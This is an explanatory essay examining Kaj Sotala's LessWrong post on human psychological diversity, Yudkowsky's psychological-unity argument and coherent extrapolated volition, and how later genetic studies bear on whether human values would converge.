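# Kaj Sotala's "The Psychological Diversity of Mankind" and whether human values would converge

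## Yudkowsky's claim that human minds are alike, and what CEV asks of them

The psychological unity of humankind is the claim that all humans share the same complex mental machinery and differ only in minor ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), argued for it in essays that shaped LessWrong, a community blog about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. On 9 May 2010, Kaj Sotala challenged the claim there in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a post that mostly summarises a book on recent human evolution. Sotala had ties to Yudkowsky's circle and later wrote the summary chapter for the book collecting Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate about AI.

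In 2004, Yudkowsky also proposed that a superintelligent AI's goal should be to act on the wishes humanity would agree on if people knew more and thought better. He called this coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. If human minds differ deeply, there may be no such agreement. Commenters under Sotala's post, chiefly the users Roko and PhilGoetz, drew that conclusion. Sotala did not, and his post mentions neither CEV nor AI. Whether the conclusion follows depends on exactly what Yudkowsky claimed about minds and how much CEV relies on that claim.

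### Why complex traits should be universal

Yudkowsky set out the case in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* on 24 June 2008. His argument concerns complex adaptations, which are evolved traits that need many genes working together, such as an eye or an emotion. Evolution cannot plan ahead, so such a trait has to evolve one gene at a time, and each gene has to be of some use when it appears.

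Suppose gene B is useful only in a body that also carries gene A. While A is rare, B doesn't help most of its carriers, so it does not spread. It starts to spread when nearly everybody has A. Yudkowsky compares B to a fur coat, which is an advantage only where the weather is reliably cold, because the other genes in the population are part of B's environment. Later a gene C can arise that needs both A and B, and the trait continues to develop this way, with each new gene relying on ones that everyone already has.

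Yudkowsky considers whether a complex trait could evolve while all the genes it requires are still uncommon. In his example, the trait requires six interdependent genes, each present in 10 percent of the population independently of the others. The chance that one person carries all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Someone who carries one of the genes has the other five with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the complete trait gave people 10 percent more surviving children, the average benefit to each gene would therefore be one ten-thousandth of one percent. A person with all six genes would also pass only about half of them to each child. Commenters disputed the assumptions, but if they hold, the genes stay rare and the trait never becomes established.

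The same shuffling of genes rules out two rival complex designs in one interbreeding population. If each design needed many genes that only some people carry, most children would inherit a scrambled mixture of both. So no race of mutants or "New Humans" could live among us with complex machinery that everyone else lacks.

Selection also uses up the variation it works on. When two alleles (alternative versions of one gene) compete, one usually replaces the other within a few hundred generations. Once genes B, C and D all depend on gene A, a mutation that would otherwise improve A is likely to break one of them, so A tends to stay unchanged. Some genes that direct the growth of a human embryo still have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies. Yudkowsky pictures the result as a thin froth of variation above "a deep, still pool of universality".

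On this account, the remaining differences between people are simple, much as one bird's feathers may be a little smoother than another's though both birds have wings. By the same reasoning, Einstein's brain had very nearly the same design as a village idiot's, with perhaps a dozen fairly common small improvements that happened to work well together. A single mutation can also disable a whole adaptation, so some people will lack one that humans normally have.

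Yudkowsky allows one exception to the rule, for the sexes. A developmental gene could in principle switch between two complex adaptations, but the better adaptation should replace the other unless something keeps the switch in two states. Sex meets that condition because neither sex can drive the other to extinction. Men and women may therefore differ in emotional make-up where selection pulls the sexes in opposite directions. Where it does not, selection on one sex changes the whole species, which is how Yudkowsky explains male nipples.

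Yudkowsky's evidence from actual humans starts with Donald Brown's list of human universals, traits so common that anthropologists hardly bother to report them. Nobody would be surprised to learn that a newly discovered tribe tells stories and jokes, holds weddings, makes promises, keeps secrets and gets sexually jealous. Yudkowsky adds that people in every known culture seem to feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and to show them with the same facial expressions. The shared expressions are stronger evidence than the other traits, because no obvious selection pressure required people to smile rather than make some other movement. But this kind of evidence shows only that a capacity is present, not how strong it is. People everywhere get jealous, for example, but some populations could get more jealous than others.

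Yudkowsky's genetic argument comes from John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, founders of evolutionary psychology, the field that explains mental traits as adaptations to ancestral conditions. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), they defend a universal human nature even though there is enough genetic variation to make every human biochemically unique. They argue that complex adaptations need many genes, and that sexual recombination would almost never bring a full set together if those genes varied from person to person. Their original argument therefore already allowed for a great deal of human variety, but only in traits that do not need many coordinated parts.

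Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, took the framework from a later Tooby and Cosmides chapter, *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), and illustrated it with an eye. If the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each depended on a separate gene that 20 percent of people carry, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Yudkowsky therefore told AI researchers to study what separates a human from an amoeba and to ignore what makes one human slightly cleverer than another. Differences between people are negligible for that purpose. It is less clear that they are negligible for the question of what people want, and evolutionary psychology's own rhetoric does not make this clearer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, one of the field's tenets is that evolved mental mechanisms define a universal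 human nature and ultimately override individual and cultural differences. The recombination argument supports the claim of a universal human nature, but it has no bearing on whether these mechanisms override those differences.

### What CEV would have an AI do

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his volition is box B. Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A has not really helped him.

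Here the corrected Fred differs from the real one by only one fact. The difference would be much larger if the question were what Fred would want the code of a superintelligent AI to look like. To answer it, Fred would need years of education, and answers to moral questions that he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI model people in enough detail to work out what such improved versions of them would want, which is their extrapolated volition. He defines humanity's extrapolated volition as what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to being the people they would like to be, and had grown up farther together.

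Knowing more covers cases like the diamond. Thinking faster covers cases like that of someone who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would prefer a simple one after a week's thought. Being more the people we wish we were is the most ambitious condition. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that the real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by the plan if he felt less hatred, so the killing is not part of his volition. The condition about growing up together requires the extrapolation to include the influence people would have on one another, since nobody's values develop in isolation.

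People also get a say in the method. The AI asks whether Fred would want a given desire to count before it counts it.

Any such forecast will be better in some places than in others, and Yudkowsky gives three rough measures of how bad it is. Spread is unpredictability, as when the most anyone can say is that you have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, you might refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. At short distance you would readily agree with the wish, at medium distance you would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

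In CEV, "coherent" means that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement against them. This differs from a majority vote because the strength and clarity of the wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them. A mild, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a firm, clear one held by 10 percent.

The AI needs less agreement to block a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. In Yudkowsky's example, there is an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. This matters for any objection based on human diversity, because people whose values differ too much to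 agree on a future may still agree on a few things to prevent.

If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI must leave the problem pending, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess. If humanity's volition as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky requires the attempt to "fail visibly and safely".

None of these rules was final. Within two days of writing them, Yudkowsky had taken the ones about coherence and influence out of the starting procedure and made them optional features of a pleasant future, because he worried that they would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He meant CEV only as the first step, a way of asking humanity what should come after it. The 60 and 10 percent figures are best read as an illustration.

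### How far CEV rests on psychological unity

In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky appeals to shared psychology a few times, for different purposes, but he doesn't argue from genetics that people's wishes would agree.

One statement of the claim comes in Yudkowsky's argument against giving an AI a short list of moral commandments. He objects that such lists make sense only to a listener who is already human, because "our shared emotional psychology is an invisible background assumption in human interactions". Humans have hundreds of drives, and an AI with ten rules would disregard all the rest. The contrast is between humans and machines, so it would hold even if humans differed a good deal from one another.

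Yudkowsky also considers a possibility that bears directly on agreement, which is that only a few people want to be better than they are. He judges it unlikely because the wish "looks culturally universal", but calls this intuition "worthless reasoning" and considers what would happen if it were wrong. Perhaps only 20 percent of people are nice, or would become nice under extrapolation. The other 80 percent might then permit anyone with computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, or might vote to exclude the 20 percent altogether. Yudkowsky calls this a real possibility under CEV and declines to rule it out in advance, because programmers who fixed the outcome would no longer be consulting humanity.

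If CEV came out badly, the programmers could instead extrapolate "an idealized generic human". That fallback assumes that a generic human can be meaningfully constructed. But another fallback on the same list is an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse people from the top percentile of niceness, so Yudkowsky evidently expected niceness to vary.

Yudkowsky does not mention the unity of human minds when he explains why people's wishes would cohere. He suggests that hatreds cancel out, because Israelis and Palestinians direct theirs at each other, while the love of a Gandhi or a Martin Luther King extends to everyone and so adds up. He also says that many disagreements rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. Others rest on impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were, or on decisions we would not want counted. If all this is not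 enough, the programmers may try a small number of other reasonable definitions of "want", provided they never force agreement where none exists and they leave "Humanity does not want anything coherent" as a possible answer.

As a procedure, CEV does not assume that human minds are alike. It is defined for any population, and returns nothing for one whose members have nothing in common. But Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a coherent, useful result depend on people starting out alike in some ways, and in 2004 he did not argue that they do. Learning a fact brings two people closer together only if they respond to it in similar ways; if they weigh it differently, it may push them further apart. The same is true of having more time to think and of becoming the person one wishes to be.

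Yudkowsky indicated that he had not written the 2008 post, *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, to fill the gap. In the comments, a reader named Z. M. Davis guessed that the post was groundwork for a more or less objective morality for humans. Davis thought the plan would fail because whatever all humans share is already present on both sides of any moral dispute and so cannot settle it. Yudkowsky replied, "that's not what this is a dependency for."

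The following day's post, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, supports him, since it was about the vast range of minds that could exist. The unity post itself complains about film scripts in which a cool, repressed AI finally snaps and makes an angry human face. The summary attached to LessWrong's 2012 rerun of the post ends with a warning that people naively expect all other minds to work like their own. The post used the similarity of human minds to explain why people are so bad at imagining anything unlike themselves.

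Five weeks later Yudkowsky applied the claim to morality. In *The Meaning of Right*, posted on 29 July 2008, he identifies what a person means by "right" with an enormous computation in that person's head, which includes every argument that would sway them. No argument could sway every possible mind, and an AI built only to make paperclips would be indifferent to all of them. But he sees much cause to hope for overlap between neurologically intact humans. He writes that "the obvious reason for hope is the psychological unity of humankind", and he also cites shared intuitions about symmetry and simplicity. For example, three people who find a pie will all think of dividing it in thirds. He allows that two people who now disagree might be much closer after a million years of informed thought, but adds that "it might not" turn out that way.

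*Interpersonal Morality*, from the same day, is firmer that human minds are alike but more cautious about whether people would agree. Its evidence for the likeness is that a reader can work out the point of a morality tale from an entirely different culture, even while rejecting it. This is weak support for shared values because, as one commenter pointed out, people can also work out in great detail what evolution "wants" and share very little with it. Yudkowsky writes that today's agreements and disagreements are poor evidence of how far humans would agree if they knew all the facts, since more knowledge might dissolve a dispute or expose an apparent consensus as an illusion. This caution weakens the arguments of CEV's critics and its defenders about equally.

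Yudkowsky relies on human similarity most openly in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, posted on 10 August 2008 in answer to the philosopher Richard Chappell. Chappell had asked how Bob and Sally can disagree about abortion if "right" refers to a computation in each person's head, since each would only be reporting on a different computation. Yudkowsky answers that people have no direct access to what their own morality implies, so Bob can be wrong about his. If Bob's and Sally's moralities are similar enough to give the same answer on abortion, they are arguing about the same thing, and at least one of them is mistaken. On this account, people can disagree about morality only if their moralities are similar. Yudkowsky extends the account even to a psychopath, provided that the psychopath, fully informed, would choose to take a pill that cured the condition. He considers it an extreme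 step to tell another human that the two of you have nothing to argue about, and would reserve that response for paperclip maximisers.

A commenter named Virge asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure that most moral disagreement came from ignorance, bad reasoning or defects, and offered sexual orientation as a case where healthy human minds plainly differ. Roko, nearly two years before Sotala's post, argued that evolution gave people a common set of "yuck" and "yum" reactions to situations their ancestors met, but nothing further in common on questions such as abortion. Yudkowsky replied that he did not claim to be sure. He kept to his biological argument, though, and expected any fundamentally different groups of human values to divide along lines such as sex, age or neurological damage, rather than between Muslims and Christians. He asked Roko, "Given the same 'yum' and 'yuck' factors,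 why would they be differently targeted?" The question supplies a premise missing from his 2004 account of CEV, that everyone has the same basic reactions. If so, full information should point them at the same things. If the reactions differ in strength from person to person, as the recombination argument allows, the question is a much weaker argument for convergence.

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky explained the principle that CEV reflects. If one of his values would fail to persuade a supermajority of fully informed humans, he thought it proper to fight for that value himself but improper to build an AI that imposed it on everyone else. This principle does not depend on people being alike, but the less alike they are, the less it would permit the AI to do.

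## What Sotala's post says, and how its evidence has held up

Sotala opens by describing the dominant view on LessWrong, which is that humankind is psychologically unified and that 50,000 years is too short for human mental machinery to have changed much. He then summarises Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009), which disputes part of this.

Cochran and Harpending agree that there has been too little time for new complex adaptations. *Human natures* (Hagen 2009), a review of their book, quotes them calling Tooby and Cosmides's argument on this point "correct". But they argue that minor adaptations, which change only one or a few genes, can spread quickly, have powerful effects and differ from region to region. Sotala reports the conclusion that human populations probably have slightly different minds for biological reasons, so psychological unity is most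 likely false.

Sotala adds the opening contrast with LessWrong's view and otherwise summarises the book. He says he picked the points that interested him most and left a lot out. He offers no evidence of his own, and he reports some of the book's guesses in much the same tone as its well-established facts, so readers need to separate the two.

Harpending was a population geneticist and anthropologist with 43 months of fieldwork in the Kalahari, and Cochran had worked in laser physics. Reviewers found the book hard to classify. Hagen thought the lactose and malaria examples were familiar and many of the others were "essentially pure speculation", and he valued the book for its bold questions rather than for proving anything. In *The Inconvenient Truth About Race* (2009), the historian Marshall Poe was more sympathetic. He accepted the population genetics but thought it an open question whether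 the known genetic differences between groups produce differences in ability.

### Dogs, foxes and blind fish

The post's first evidence is that animal behaviour can change fast. People domesticated dogs about 15,000 years ago, and most modern breeds are at most a couple of centuries old. A border collie learns a new command after about five repetitions and then obeys it 95 percent of the time, while a basset hound needs 80 to 100 repetitions to obey it 25 percent of the time. Sotala also repeats a count of dog attacks in the US between 1982 and 2006 that attributes 1,110 to pit bull terriers and one to border collies. That comparison is weak because it ignores how many dogs of each breed there were and what sort of people owned them.

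Later work suggests that breed matters less to dog behaviour than the post's example implies. Morrill and colleagues (2022), in *Ancestry-Inclusive Dog Genomics Challenges Popular Breed Stereotypes*, surveyed the owners of more than 18,000 dogs and sequenced the DNA of about 2,000. Most behavioural traits were heritable, but breed explained only about 9 percent of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs. Breed better predicted how readily a dog follows commands, which is roughly what the collie and basset figures measure, so the post's example comes from the part of dog behaviour where breeds differ most.

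The other animal case is a Russian experiment that produced friendly foxes in forty years. Their coats also grew lighter and their skulls rounder, and some had floppy ears. Lord and colleagues (2020), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the founding animals to Canadian fur farms, where breeders had been selecting foxes for decades. Some of the supposed side effects of tameness predated the experiment. Selection for tameness still worked, so the foxes remain good evidence that temperament can respond quickly, though not that a wild animal can become a domestic one in forty years.

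In both cases breeders chose which animals mated, and selection was much stricter than in ordinary human life. The experiments show what selection can do to behaviour, but not how much selection humans have undergone.

Sotala's third point is that traits can disappear faster than they evolve. A useless adaptation that lowers fitness soon disappears, as when fish in lightless caves lose their sight within a few thousand years. Yudkowsky had allowed for such losses. Some broken versions of human genes have spread because they were useful. One is CCR5-Δ32, a deletion that disables a receptor on immune cells and protects people with two copies from HIV. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, found that the share of gene copies with this deletion rose from about 2 percent to about 8 percent between 6,000 and 2,000 years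 ago. But Sotala gives no example of a mental adaptation that one human population has lost and another has kept.

### What the 85/15 split leaves open

In 1972, the geneticist Richard Lewontin calculated that about 85 percent of human genetic variation lies between individuals within a group, and only about 15 percent between groups. His calculation is often used to argue against important group differences. Sotala accepts the figures but, following the book, argues that they don't show how much groups differ in their traits. About 70 percent of genetic variation in dogs is also within breeds, yet Great Danes and Chihuahuas are obviously different.

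This is because small differences at many genes can add up. Suppose 100 genes affect height, each with a "tall" version, and count one copy of each gene per person. Each tall version has a frequency of 60 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B. At any single gene, only 4 percent of the variation lies between the groups. But the average person has 60 tall versions in A and 40 in B, while the standard deviation within each group is only about 5. The groups therefore differ by about four standard deviations and hardly overlap.

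This works only because every difference points the same way. If the direction were random from gene to gene, most of the differences would cancel, leaving a typical gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Something like selection has to line them up. Hagen notes that Lewontin himself accepted that this had happened for a group of traits including skin colour, hair form and nose shape. So the book's reply to the 85/15 argument is correct, but it only removes an objection. The 85/15 split doesn't show whether selection has lined up the genes behind any mental trait.

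### How fast new alleles spread

Lactose tolerance is the post's best example of recent change. According to Sotala's summary, nobody in central and northern Europe had the allele for it 7,000 to 8,000 years ago. By 3,000 years ago about 25 percent of people in central Europe had it, and about 80 percent of central and northern Europeans have it today. Cochran and Harpending also suggest that milk-drinking herders spread the Indo-European languages, because dairying yields about five times as many calories per acre as raising cattle for meat. Hagen calls the genetic change a minute adjustment to the human blueprint, but agrees that it would have had a huge effect on history if Cochran and Harpending are right.

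The book's larger claim is that beneficial mutations have been appearing and spreading about 100 times faster over the past few thousand years than over the past few million. Cochran told Scientific American that this happened because selection became stronger once people took up farming, and because a larger population produces more favourable mutations.

Sotala gets one figure wrong. He writes that mutations which used to occur every 10,000 years or so were now appearing every 400. Cochran and Harpending wrote every 100,000 years, which fits their population estimates. They estimate that the number of modern humans grew from a quarter of a million 60,000 years ago to 60 million by 3,000 years ago. This is a 240-fold increase, and 100,000 divided by 240 is about 417.

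A larger population produces more mutations, but each one has to spread through more people. A selective sweep, in which a beneficial allele spreads until nearly everyone carries it, takes roughly (2/s) ln(2N) generations, where N is the number of people and s is the selection coefficient, the proportional advantage the allele gives in surviving offspring. With s = 0.03, a sweep takes about 875 generations among 250,000 people and 1,240 among 60 million. The second population is 240 times larger, but the sweep takes only 1.4 times as long because a successful allele multiplies exponentially while it is rare. The core of the book's case is therefore sound, since population growth brings in far more new alleles and slows their spread relatively little.

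At 25 years a generation, those sweeps would take about 22,000 and 31,000 years, but farming is only about 10,000 years old. If selection began to favor a new allele after farming started, most populations should therefore still contain both it and the older version. The sweeps would also take longer than the few hundred generations that Yudkowsky allowed for one allele to replace another.

When the book came out, most of the evidence for recent sweeps came from living people. In *Localizing Recent Adaptive Evolution in the Human Genome*, Williamson, Hubisz and colleagues (2007) found strong signs of sweeps in 101 regions of the genome. Geneticists can now use ancient DNA to track changes in allele frequencies over time. Akbari and colleagues used DNA from 15,836 ancient people, who lived in Europe and the Near East over a span of 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. For each variant,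 they tested whether steady selection in one direction predicted its frequency better than ancestry alone.

They identified 479 places in the genome with more than a 99 percent probability of selection, and estimated that the real number exceeds 3,800. The largest earlier study of this kind had found 21. The 479 include the region around the lactase gene. Selection favoured lighter skin at nine of the places and darker skin at none. This strongly supports Sotala's report that hundreds of sweeps are still under way, at least in that part of the world.

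But the advantages are mostly smaller than Harpending and Cochran supposed in their book. Sotala gives a fitness gain of 2 or 3 percent as the minimum for alleles such as those for light skin and lactose tolerance. Harpending and Cochran put the lactase advantage above 10 percent in *Q&A with Harpending and Cochran* (2010), a session with LessWrong readers prompted by the post. Akbari and colleagues found a median advantage of 0.86 percent and a maximum of 4.3 percent, excluding a cluster of immune genes called the HLA region. An allele with the median advantage would take more than 100,000 years to spread through a population of 60 million.

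Their results also count against new mutations as the main source of change. In about a third of cases, selection favoured the ancestral version of the gene, and in another third it favoured a mutation much older than the sweep would require. At most a third look like classic sweeps, in which selection favours a new mutation from the start. Population growth did produce many new variants, as the University of Washington reported in *Harmful protein coding mutations in people arose largely in the past 5000 to 10000 years* (2012). But the finding concerned harmful mutations, each of which is rare. Over 86 percent of them arose in that period.

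The hundredfold acceleration remains unconfirmed. Akbari and colleagues point out that if selection had been this widespread for tens of thousands of years, human populations should differ completely at many genes, but they do so at only a handful. Selection may have intensified after farming, as the book claims, or it may keep changing direction before sweeps can finish. There is evidence for both. Selection on immune traits grew stronger in the Bronze Age, while one allele that increases the risk of tuberculosis rose to about 9 percent and then fell back to 3 percent. Steady directional selection accounts for only about 2 percent of the changes in allele frequency that Akbari and colleagues measured, and migration, chance and other forms of selection account for the rest.

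### Neanderthals and the cultural change of 40,000 years ago

Sotala next reports the book's explanation for a burst of art, ornament and long-distance trade that began 30,000 to 40,000 years ago. Cochran and Harpending suggest that modern humans gained useful alleles by interbreeding with Neanderthals, and that these alleles made the new culture possible. Most experts doubted the interbreeding when Poe reviewed the book in 2009, but the first draft of the Neanderthal genome, published in the same month as Sotala's post, showed that it had happened. Rogers (2018) recalls in *Henry C. Harpending* that Harpending had been arguing for such mixing since the mid-2000s.

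Interbreeding also introduces an allele at a higher frequency than a new mutation would have. In the Q&A, the authors calculated that a Neanderthal allele starting at 2 percent would probably be above 50 percent today if its advantage exceeded 0.2 percent. That is correct if selection was steady for 50,000 years. But according to *Inferring archaic introgression from hominin genetic data*, the Neanderthal share of the whole genome has stayed near 2.5 percent for over 40,000 years, with at least weak selection against it.

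The link to culture is much weaker, and the authors called it likely but "not a lock". The post mentions two candidate genes, one for brain size and one for speech. The speech gene is FOXP2, the authors' favourite candidate in the Q&A. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* confirms that Neanderthals had the two protein changes that distinguish the human version from the chimpanzee one. But *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (Atkinson et al., 2018) found that the original sign of a recent sweep came from the mix of people in the sample. Common variants of the gene don't seem to matter much either. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences in Language Development* tested 13 of them in 812 people and found no effect on language ability.

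The evidence for microcephalin, the brain-size candidate, has held up no better. Mekel-Bobrov and colleagues had already tested the gene's supposedly favoured variant in 2007, in *The ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM and Microcephalin is not explained by increased intelligence*, and found no link with test scores.

Even if the Neanderthal story were true, it would be little evidence for psychological diversity, because it describes a change that everyone ended up sharing. In the book's account, as Poe summarises it, the new alleles were so useful that they spread across Eurasia and Africa until humanity was again one genetic type.

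### Brains and temperament

Sotala lists new, mostly regional versions, dating from the last 10,000 years, of genes that affect serotonin, the growth of nerve fibres and the layers of the cerebral cortex. The list shows that brain genes vary, but not that the variants change how anyone thinks or feels. A LessWrong reader raised this in the Q&A, asking why genetic studies had found so few common alleles with large effects on the mind if selection had recently favoured mental traits. Harpending suggested some possibilities and then admitted, "I have no coherent answer to your question!"

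Behavioural traits are probably influenced by very many genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Akbari and colleagues found that strongly selected variants contributed 5.7 times their expected share to inherited differences in blood, immune and inflammatory traits. The figures were 1.2 for behavioural traits and 1.0 for psychiatric traits, neither clearly different from chance. But they did find changes in these kinds of traits when they used polygenic scores, which add up thousands of alleles weighted by their estimated effect on a trait today. Over 10,000 years, the average score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74 standard deviations, while the score for intelligence-test performance rose by 0.74 and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63.

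These results are the best evidence so far that selection has acted on alleles that affect the mind. Similar results have misled geneticists before, because migration can produce patterns that look like selection. The score for height, for example, seemed to change enormously over time, but the signal disappeared when Akbari and colleagues corrected for ancestry. The schooling result remained after that correction and also appeared when they used effect sizes measured in East Asians. A smaller family-based test, which avoids the ancestry problem, gave weaker support.

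It is much harder to say what selection was favouring. Most of the societies concerned had no schools or intelligence tests, and the alleles overlap heavily with ones that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. Most of the change happened more than 2,000 years ago, and in twentieth-century Iceland selection lowered the schooling score. The score for brain volume showed no trend, although Sotala reports that European skulls have shrunk by 10 percent in 20,000 years. More importantly for the post's thesis, the study follows one region through time and does not compare it with others, so populations elsewhere may have changed in the same direction or not at all.

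The book's claims about temperament have much less evidence behind them. Sotala reports that descendants of farmers and the lower classes may be less aggressive and more submissive than other people, because crowded societies punished aggression and rulers killed those who defied them. The only evidence Hagen found for this was one allele of a dopamine receptor gene, DRD4, that is uncommon in East Asia. The allele slightly raises the risk of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and the authors infer that it might also make adults aggressive. Hagen judged this "shaky at best" and mentioned a rival idea, that the allele encourages migration. Hagen found no evidence in the book for the related claim that farming made people more hardworking and self-denying.

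The argument is also in tension with another part of the post. Sotala reports that rulers left far more descendants than their subjects, and that 16 million men in central Asia descend from Genghis Khan. As a commenter pointed out, submissiveness would surely have been a handicap for rulers, so selection might have kept a mixture of temperaments instead of making everyone meeker.

Harpending's own earlier work suggests another way groups could differ. In the 1980s he and the anthropologist Patricia Draper studied children who grew up with and without an involved father, and found similar contrasts in behaviour across very different societies. As Rogers explains, they proposed that all humans have an evolved ability to sense what kind of household they are born into and develop accordingly, rather than attributing the contrasts to genetic differences. On that theory, two populations with the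 same genes could have quite different temperaments.

### The claim about Ashkenazi intelligence

The most disputed claim in the book is that Ashkenazi Jews evolved higher intelligence in medieval Europe. Sotala gives their average IQ as 112 to 115 and reports that most were moneylenders by 1100. Cochran and Harpending argue that success in such work required intelligence, that successful people had larger families, and that intermarriage was too rare to dilute the effect much. As genetic evidence, they point to several inherited diseases that are unusually common among Ashkenazim. They propose that one copy of a responsible allele raises intelligence while two copies cause illness.

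The main alternative explanation is chance. If a population passes through a bottleneck, a harmful allele that one founder happened to carry can become common without being useful. The authors replied that the diseases cluster in a few biochemical pathways, which chance would not explain, and that Ashkenazim have too much genetic diversity for a severe bottleneck. In 2014, however, Carmi and colleagues inferred a bottleneck 32 generations ago. Rogers, who had often published with Harpending, accepts that the bottleneck happened but considers it too mild to weaken the argument, since a reduction to about 250 people followed by rapid growth would remove only about 1 percent of the population's genetic diversity.

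This defence is weaker than it looks because that measure of diversity depends mostly on common alleles, and the disease alleles are rare. Among 250 founders, a single copy already has a frequency of 0.2 percent, and chance could multiply that frequency over the next few generations. A bottleneck can therefore barely reduce overall diversity and still make some rare diseases much more common. The clustering in a few pathways is the better argument, but it does not show that the alleles affect intelligence.

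Hagen thought more theoretical debate was pointless, because the authors had named about 20 alleles and researchers could check whether people with one copy score higher. In the Q&A, Harpending said that the allele for torsion dystonia, a movement disorder, adds about ten IQ points, but he cited no study there and ended his answer with "I am just babbling". Average scores can't show whether the difference is genetic, because the environment also affects them. They rose in many countries during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause, and Harpending himself favored vaccination and antibiotics as the explanation.

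## Whether the evidence contradicts psychological unity

Cochran and Harpending accept Yudkowsky's argument about complex adaptations, and Yudkowsky accepts that people differ in simpler ways. Sotala's readers therefore disagreed about whether Cochran and Harpending's book contradicted Yudkowsky.

### Surface differences and deep structure

In the comments on *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a reader called JanetK argued that Yudkowsky was describing the deep structure of human bodies and minds, while the book was describing fairly superficial differences. JanetK's example was skin. All humans have skin that differs from that of other animals in its hair, sweat glands and fat, but its colour depends on a few genes and adapts to local sunlight within perhaps 20,000 to 50,000 years.

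SilasBarta, another reader, saw a real conflict, interpreting Yudkowsky as expecting little divergence because little time has passed since humans left their ancestral environment. If selection can change minds within that time, this reason for expecting unity no longer holds.

This reply fits the view that Sotala attributes to LessWrong better than it fits Yudkowsky's own post. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* mainly argues that the shuffling of genes breaks up rival designs in an interbreeding population, however old the species is. Time matters mostly for populations that have stopped interbreeding, since each could then complete a complex adaptation of its own. Yudkowsky mentions this only in remarking that no known tribe has been isolated long enough to stop smiling. Elsewhere in the thread, SilasBarta made a milder complaint, seeing "a lot of tension" but perhaps no direct contradiction.

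A difference can be minor in its genetic design and still have large effects on behaviour, so the remaining dispute is about what counts as minor. A reader called Kutta similarly noted that nobody had said how much divergence would count as "much", so the two sides might mean different things by unity. Kutta used a scale that included rocks, lizards and humans, on which all people are close together. Kutta also suspected that we overrate human differences because we evolved to notice very fine ones.

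That scale is much too coarse for judging whether two people want the same things. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] The Psychological Unity of Humankind* had a similar worry about Yudkowsky's use of natural selection as an example of an alien intelligence, comparing it to contemplating a light-year to understand the distance to Mars. One of Sotala's readers asked the more useful question: "just how much variation is how much of a problem for what?" For CEV, a difference between people matters if it would change what somebody wants after reflection, even if it is tiny compared with the difference between a human and a lizard.

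People can also easily redescribe a difference as a similarity. SilasBarta told a story about a teacher who found it hilarious that a pupil who had read about the Reformation stressed the second syllable of "Protestant". SilasBarta thought this showed two kinds of mind, since what was obvious to the teacher was not obvious to the pupil. Another reader thought it showed one kind, because computer geeks sneer in the same way at people who can't understand computers. Both descriptions are fair, but if any disagreement can count as one shared mechanism with different contents, psychological unity becomes very hard to refute and less useful for predicting whether people will agree.

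### What border collies inherited from wolves

Dogs offer a test of how much a simple genetic change can do. In *Q&A with Harpending and Cochran*, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute contrasted simple traits such as height, which breeders can alter easily, with complex adaptations, which are much harder to produce. A reader, mattnewport, objected that breeders had also produced complex behaviour. He had grown up with border collies, which try to herd everything, as other breeds typically don't.

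Salamon asked whether wolves already did something similar. She suspected that the bloodhound's nose, another of mattnewport's examples, needed only more smell receptors of the existing kinds, or more brain cells devoted to smell. She said she would be proved wrong if, for example, bloodhounds could detect many compounds that wolves can't. Sotala then recalled that the book describes herding as a wolf behaviour that breeders strengthened. Harpending agreed, and explained that wolves hunting in packs have to manage herds of prey and predict what the animals will do.

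Later research supports Salamon's guess. According to *The Role of Olfaction in Dogs*, wolves hunt by fixing their eyes on their prey, then stalking, chasing, biting, killing and eating it. *Genomic characterization of an Apennine heeling dog population* explains that breeders of herding dogs enhanced the stare, the stalk and the chase and inhibited the final bite and kill. *Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal Neurological Genes for Dog Herding* identified seven candidate genes and suggests that the relevant variants mostly affect when and where genes are active, as one would expect if breeders were adjusting existing mechanisms. Training also accounts for some of the complex behavior seen at sheepdog trials, and *The Influence of Environmental and Genetic Factors and Training Background* considers it necessary even for dogs with the right genes.

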